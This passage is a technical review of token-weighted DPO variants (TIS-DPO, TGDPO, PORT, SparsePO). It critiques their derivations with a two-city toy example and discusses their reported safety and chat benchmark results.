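TIS-DPO, TGDPO, SparsePO and PORT treat the optimum of plain DPO on the given data as the wrong target. TIS-DPO aims for the result of training on a better-balanced dataset, and PORT for the result of training on correctly labelled data. TGDPO and SparsePO aim for policies that depart further from the reference model at some tokens than at others. All four are therefore meant to shift the optimum, and we need to check whether their weights produce the intended shift.

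### TIS-DPO: an imagined dataset

Preferred responses contain bad tokens too, and DPO raises them along with the good ones. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, imagine an ideal dataset without this problem, in which the next token has the same expected reward $R^*$ at every point in the text. Among datasets with this property, they take the one closest to the real data in KL divergence. If $D$ gives the real frequencies of the next token and $r$ is a token's reward, the ideal frequencies are

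$$D^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \frac{D(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{w(y_t)},\qquad w(y_t)=k\,e^{\mu r(y_t)},$$

where $\mu$ brings the expected reward to $R^*$ and $k$ makes the frequencies sum to one.

Nobody can collect this dataset, but importance sampling can estimate averages over it. It draws samples from another distribution and weights each by the ratio of its probabilities under the two, which here is $1/w$. Dividing a token's reward by $w$ has the same effect as multiplying its β by $w$, so the final loss multiplies each log-ratio by $w$.

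Liu and colleagues set μ to 1 for chosen responses, so that good tokens count more, and to −1 for rejected responses, so that bad tokens count more. These signs imply an odd ideal dataset, in which good answers are less clearly separated from bad ones than in the real data. Suppose 90 percent of chosen responses say Canberra and 10 percent say Sydney, the rejected responses have the opposite split, and Canberra has a reward of 1 and Sydney 0. In the ideal dataset, Canberra falls to 77 percent of the chosen responses and rises to 23 percent of the rejected ones.

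A constant μ also does not satisfy the definition, because the expected reward then varies with the preceding text. Where only one token can follow, the expected reward is that token's reward whatever μ is, so no choice of μ can make it equal $R^*$.

Liu and colleagues call their estimate unbiased. Their proof shows that dividing each token's advantage by $w$ and averaging over the real data gives the average advantage over the ideal data. This is correct if the weights are exact and the preceding text is equally common in both datasets, but changing earlier tokens would normally change how common that text is. The next step of the derivation draws tokens from the policy instead of the data, so dividing by $w$, the ratio between the two datasets, no longer corrects anything. That step also assumes that $w$ is the same for every possible next token, although its formula depends on the token's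 reward. The proof therefore applies to an intermediate objective and doesn't show that TIS-DPO's loss leads to the policy DPO would learn from the ideal data.

In practice, the token rewards have to come from somewhere. TIS-DPO estimates them as $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, where $\pi^+$ is a model that favours good tokens and $\pi^-$ one that favours bad tokens. The paper tries three ways to build the two models:

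- prompt one model to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one;
- fine-tune one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected responses;
- train one copy with DPO on the data and another with the labels swapped.

The method limits each estimate to between −0.5 and 1.5 and sets $k$ to 1, so weights range from 0.61 to 4.5 in chosen responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones. As in DPO-Shift, a response has different scores when it wins and when it loses, so in general no policy fits all comparisons among three or more responses. Shared openings also don't cancel. If a shared token has an estimated reward of 0.5, its weight is 1.65 in the chosen response and 0.61 in the rejected one. The difference leaves a coefficient of 1.04β, about as large as DPO's coefficient on an ordinary token.

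The safety results are nevertheless striking. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe:

| Model and training data | Plain DPO | TIS-DPO, prompts | TIS-DPO, fine-tuning | TIS-DPO, DPO models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.4 | 75.9 | 89.6 | 96.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Anthropic HH | 56.7 | 55.9 | 81.4 | 92.6 |
| Mistral 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.2 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 98.7 |
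| Mistral 7B, Anthropic HH | 63.3 | 61.8 | 81.4 | 92.6 |

Helpfulness scores changed little in most settings. Unlike most papers on token weights, this one includes a run with every weight set to 1, which scored 74.9 on the first row. The weights therefore account for nearly all of that gain. A run with random weights scored 21, but its weights were drawn from between −0.5 and 1.5, and the negative ones lowered the probability of chosen tokens.

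The control shows that the weights matter, but it doesn't show that they simulate the ideal dataset. The weights also push the policy toward tokens that $\pi^+$ prefers, in both chosen and rejected responses. This push is easy to see in TGDPO, which uses simpler weights.

### TGDPO: normalizing terms that don't cancel

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, also use token rewards from an earlier model. At each prefix $s$, they maximize

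$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta f(s,a)}-\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right],\qquad\text{with solution}\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta f(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the unknown true reward of a token and $f$ is a positive number computed from the estimated reward. Tokens with equal rewards can have their probabilities changed by different amounts relative to the reference model. With β = 1 and a reward of 1, a token's probability is multiplied by 7.4 before normalization if $f=0.5$, but by only 1.6 if $f=2$.

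This solution treats each token as a separate problem and ignores how the token affects the rest of the response. Zhu and colleagues justify the split by proving that the sum of the separate maxima is at least the maximum of the whole problem. This upper bound doesn't imply that the separate solutions are optimal together.

Solving for the reward and summing over a response leaves a term $\beta f\log Z(s)$ for every token. As in Se-DPO, these terms don't cancel between the two responses. If φ is the weighted margin and δ collects the leftover terms, the predicted preference is $\sigma(\varphi+\delta)$. TGDPO justifies dropping δ with a theorem that $\sigma(\varphi+\delta)$ and $\sigma(\varphi)$ have the same maxima, because δ doesn't depend on the policy and the sigmoid is always increasing.

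The theorem is true for one pair with one label. Training, however, minimizes a sum over comparisons, whose gradient is

$$-\sum_i \sigma\big(-(\varphi_i+\delta_i)\big)\,\nabla\varphi_i.$$

Removing $\delta_i$ keeps each term's direction but changes its size, which can move the minimum because that is where the terms balance. In the choice between two cities, suppose δ favours Canberra by 1. Fitting a 90 percent preference then requires a φ of 1.2. If the city has a weight of 1, this puts Canberra at 77 percent, compared with 90 percent without δ.

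Policy-independent constants can change the optimum. Adding 4.4 in Canberra's favour to every comparison, for example, would lower it from 90 percent to 10 percent. Zhu and colleagues use the same theorem to derive SimPO's margin and the length penalty in another method, R-DPO, as harmless additions, but both can change the optimum too.

For the practical method, they train a model with DPO, estimate each token's reward as $\hat r=\hat\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and then train again from the original model. Chosen tokens have a weight of $1+\alpha\hat r$ and rejected tokens $1-\alpha\hat r$. (TIS-DPO's weights, $e^{\hat r}$ and $e^{-\hat r}$, are nearly the same when the estimates are small and α is 1.) With $\ell_t$ as the log-ratio of each token, the margin becomes

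$$\beta\Big[\sum_{y_w}\ell_t-\sum_{y_l}\ell_t\Big]+\alpha\beta\Big[\sum_{y_w}\hat r_t\,\ell_t+\sum_{y_l}\hat r_t\,\ell_t\Big].$$

The first bracket gives DPO's margin. The second does not depend on which response won, and it grows when the policy moves each token in the same direction as the earlier DPO model did. TGDPO is thus DPO plus a bonus for following an already trained model. As in DPO-Shift, the bonus prevents an exact fit among three or more responses unless it is zero for each of them.

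The method beat DPO in all four main settings on two chat benchmarks, though without a correction for answer length:

| Model and source of labels | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 42.5 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 | 35.8 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
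| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 30.7 |

The weights seem too close to 1 to have produced the gain in the first row. The paper lists $\hat\beta=0.01$ and α = 0.5 for that run, so a token in a chosen response that the DPO model made ten times as likely would have a weight of only 1.01. The loss would then be almost plain DPO with the same β of 0.1, which scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval and 26.7 on Arena-Hard. Perhaps the code leaves out the factor $\hat\beta$. The weight would then be 2.15, but a chosen token that became a tenth as likely would have a weight of −0.15, and the theory requires positive weights.

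Zhu and colleagues also report that TGDPO keeps its quality when they train until the loss levels off, while DPO falls back to 30.7 and 17.9. Staying near a good earlier model might help preserve quality. Comparing the losses is less informative, because the bonus alone can lower TGDPO's loss, including on text that both responses share.

### PORT: label noise and distortion

People sometimes mark the wrong response as better, and the target of Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, a paper from a different group, is the policy that DPO would learn from correct labels. Let $g$ be the gradient of plain DPO on correct labels, $g_w$ the gradient of the weighted loss on correct labels, and $\tilde g_w$ the gradient of the weighted loss on the labels as given. The error of a weighted update splits into two parts:

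$$\tilde g_w-g=\underbrace{(\tilde g_w-g_w)}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{(g_w-g)}_{\text{distortion on clean data}}.$$

To find the noise part, take a pair with margin $m$. Swapping its label changes the loss from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, an increase of exactly $m$. Let η be the probability that the pair's label is wrong, and let $\delta_t$ now stand for the log-ratio of the chosen token at position $t$ minus that of the rejected token at the same position. If swapping the responses leaves the weights unchanged, the noise part is

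$$\tilde g_w-g_w=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta\sum_t w_t\nabla\delta_t\Big].$$

Tokens do the most damage when the label is likely to be wrong and the gradient is large.

The distortion part measures how far reweighting pulls training away from the clean objective. At plain DPO's optimum on correct labels, $g$ is zero, so any nonzero $g_w$ moves the policy away from that optimum. For example, a weight of five on the city name would move Canberra from 90 percent toward 61 percent even if every label were right.

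Zhu and colleagues bound both parts and choose the weights that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_t\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big]+\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[w_t\log w_t\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb{E}[w_t]=1.$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence between the reweighted and the original data, which stands in for the distortion. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_t$ to zero gives $\eta\|\nabla\delta_t\|+(\log w_t+1)/\lambda=\text{constant}$, and therefore

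$$w_t\propto\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big).$$

A small λ keeps the weights nearly equal, and a large one gives the riskiest tokens almost no weight. Because the weights must average 1, they can shift influence away from noisier tokens but can't correct noise that affects all tokens equally.

Minimizing two upper bounds doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so the paper adds a condition under which slight reweighting helps. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, this condition fails at the start of training, when reweighting removes more signal than noise. It can hold later, once the model separates most correctly labelled pairs and the flipped pairs dominate the gradient.

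During training, η is unknown and per-token gradient norms are expensive, so PORT substitutes a ranking. It pools the probabilities of all chosen and rejected tokens in a batch. If $F$ is the fraction of them that are lower than a given token's, the weight at position $t$ is

$$w_t=\gamma\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big).$$

A rejected token that ranks above its chosen counterpart suggests a wrong label and lowers the weight. One figure caption prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would raise the weight. Across 8,752 tokens, the rank gap had a correlation of 0.45 with the product of the noise rate and the gradient norm, so it explains about a fifth of the variation in that product.

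The substitute drops two assumptions of the theory. Its weights don't average 1, and they change when the label is swapped. Because of the second change, PORT gives more weight to labels that agree with the current model. This helps if the model is usually right, but when the model is wrong, the correct label loses weight.

With the chosen settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0, so no token counts less than in plain DPO. In the two-city example, suppose 30 percent of the labels are flipped, which turns a true preference of 90 percent into an apparent 66. Plain DPO's optimum is then 66 percent Canberra, and a weight of 0.30 on the city would restore 90 percent. PORT's weights barely correct the optimum, and their overall size works against the correction. They would put the balance point at 67 percent if Canberra had the largest possible rank advantage, and at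 61 percent if the two cities ranked equally.

PORT still did better than plain DPO on data with deliberately flipped labels. The next table gives the percentage of Llama 2 7B's responses that a safety classifier judged safe after the model was trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data. SamS chooses which pairs to train on, β-DPO adjusts β by batch, and Dr.DPO reweights whole pairs.

| Labels flipped | DPO | SamS | β-DPO | Dr.DPO | PORT |
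|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 53 | 54 | 52 | 56 |
| 30% | 42 | 53 | 51 | 50 | 55 |
| 40% | 38 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 53 |

When 40 percent of the preference labels were flipped, with flips more likely on close pairs, PORT scored 49 and Dr.DPO scored 44. On AlpacaFarm, a general instruction-following dataset, with 30 percent of labels flipped, PORT won 67.6 percent of comparisons with the starting Llama model, compared with 64.8 percent for SamS and 56.8 percent for DPO. On Qwen3 4B, PORT and SamS were nearly level, at 53.6 and 53.8 percent respectively.

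The safety test has only 100 prompts, so PORT's lead over the best alternative is two to five answers. The classifier also counts irrelevant text as safe. In the paper's example of a safe answer, a user asks how to push a sister into a river, and the PORT model rambles about Mother's Day and ice cream.

The gains probably come from the path that training takes. Each pair has one label, and a lower relative weight on labels that contradict the model slows the memorization of flipped ones. However, γ alone makes the early updates 50 percent larger, and in the paper's hyperparameter search it affected the margin on held-out pairs much more than ρ did. A run with ρ = 0 would have isolated the effect of γ. The experiments also include no run with unflipped labels, so they don't measure the distortion term that the theory is designed to limit.

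### A fixed point instead of a minimum

PORT recomputes its weights at every step from the current policy, but blocks gradients through them. The policy can't lower the loss by adjusting the weights, and each update treats them as constants. With $\theta$ as the model's parameters, training can settle only where

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta;w)\Big|_{w=w(\theta)}=0.$$

This is a fixed point, where the policy is stationary under the weights computed from it. The loss changes with every update, so the policy generally doesn't minimize any one fixed loss. There can be several such points.

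An exaggerated version of PORT's rule shows the difference. Suppose people have no preference between Canberra and Sydney, the reference model is evenly split, and β is 1. Let each comparison have a weight of $e^{2d}$, where $d$ is the winner's current probability minus the loser's. Plain DPO stays at 50 percent. With this rule, an even split is still a fixed point, but it is unstable. If early updates happen to favour one city, its comparisons gain weight, and training settles at 71 percent for that city. In this example, ρ would have to exceed 1 to cause this, and PORT's ρ is only 0.3. Even so, training with PORT's rule can end at a different point than it would with any weights fixed in advance.

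If gradients passed through the weights, the loss in the same example would have its minimum at 83 percent for either city. The policy would move further because it could reduce the loss by shrinking the weight on comparisons it gets wrong.

In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) train the weights directly through the loss. They argue that only a few tokens need to stay close to the reference model and that freeing the rest would make responses more diverse. A small network takes the reference model's internal vectors as input and outputs two weights, or masks, for each token. One multiplies the token's log-ratio, and the other multiplies a KL term added to the margin. The masks can be shared or separate, and many of their values are exactly zero.

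For a fixed mask $m(s)$ that depends only on the preceding text, their objective has the solution

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}{\beta\,m(s)}\right),$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the response. This is a per-token temperature, as in the exact solution for TwDPO, except that it values each token by the reference model's continuations. The step from this solution to the loss contains a sign error. The derivation averages $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the reference model's tokens, which gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)$, but the paper writes $+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The loss therefore subtracts a KL term for the chosen response where the derivation would add one.

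When the mask is learned along with the policy, the loss is still a single fixed function of the two, but minimizing it doesn't determine the policy. Suppose the model's only choice is the city. Both answers then share the same prefix, so the KL terms cancel and the loss depends only on the mask times the log-ratio gap. With β = 1, fitting a 90 percent preference requires this product to be 2.2. A mask of 5 fits perfectly with a 61 percent probability of Canberra, a mask of 1 with 90 percent, and a mask of 0.5 with 99 percent.

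In one experiment, Christopoulou and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of the masks. In the city example, such a penalty would favour ever smaller masks, which need ever larger log-ratio gaps, and would drive Canberra toward 100 percent instead of selecting the 90 percent solution. Real training stops long before that, and the policy it reaches depends on how quickly the mask and the policy learn relative to each other.

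On film reviews, about 80 percent of SparsePO's log-ratio masks were zero at the start of training, and in some runs this fell to about 20 percent. SparsePO reached policies much further from the reference model than the other methods, with little or no loss of reward, which fits its stated aim.

SparsePO's effect on other abilities was mixed. Before preference training, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model averaged 7.2 on a set of reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. After training on dialogue preferences, it averaged 6.7 with SparsePO's shared masks and 5.7 with DPO. In programming, the model trained with shared masks solved 64.8 percent of the MBPP test problems within 100 attempts, compared with 62.4 percent for the model trained with DPO. On HumanEval, the shared-mask model solved 42.7 percent and the DPO model solved 46.3 percent.

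The paper also tests a variant, MaPO, that takes its masks from the reference model's activations instead of learning them. It averaged 6.5 on the same reasoning benchmarks, close to SparsePO, so learning the masks may add little. MaPO's weights stay fixed during training, but the printed formula subtracts the response's average activation, so they sum to zero over each response. Some tokens would then have negative weights, which the theory rules out, so the code presumably includes a further step. Subtracting the average also makes each weight depend on later tokens, so the formula for the optimum doesn't apply to MaPO. That formula would apply to SparsePO if the learned masks were positive and depended only on the preceding text, and if one froze them and then trained a new policy from the reference model with the sign corrected.
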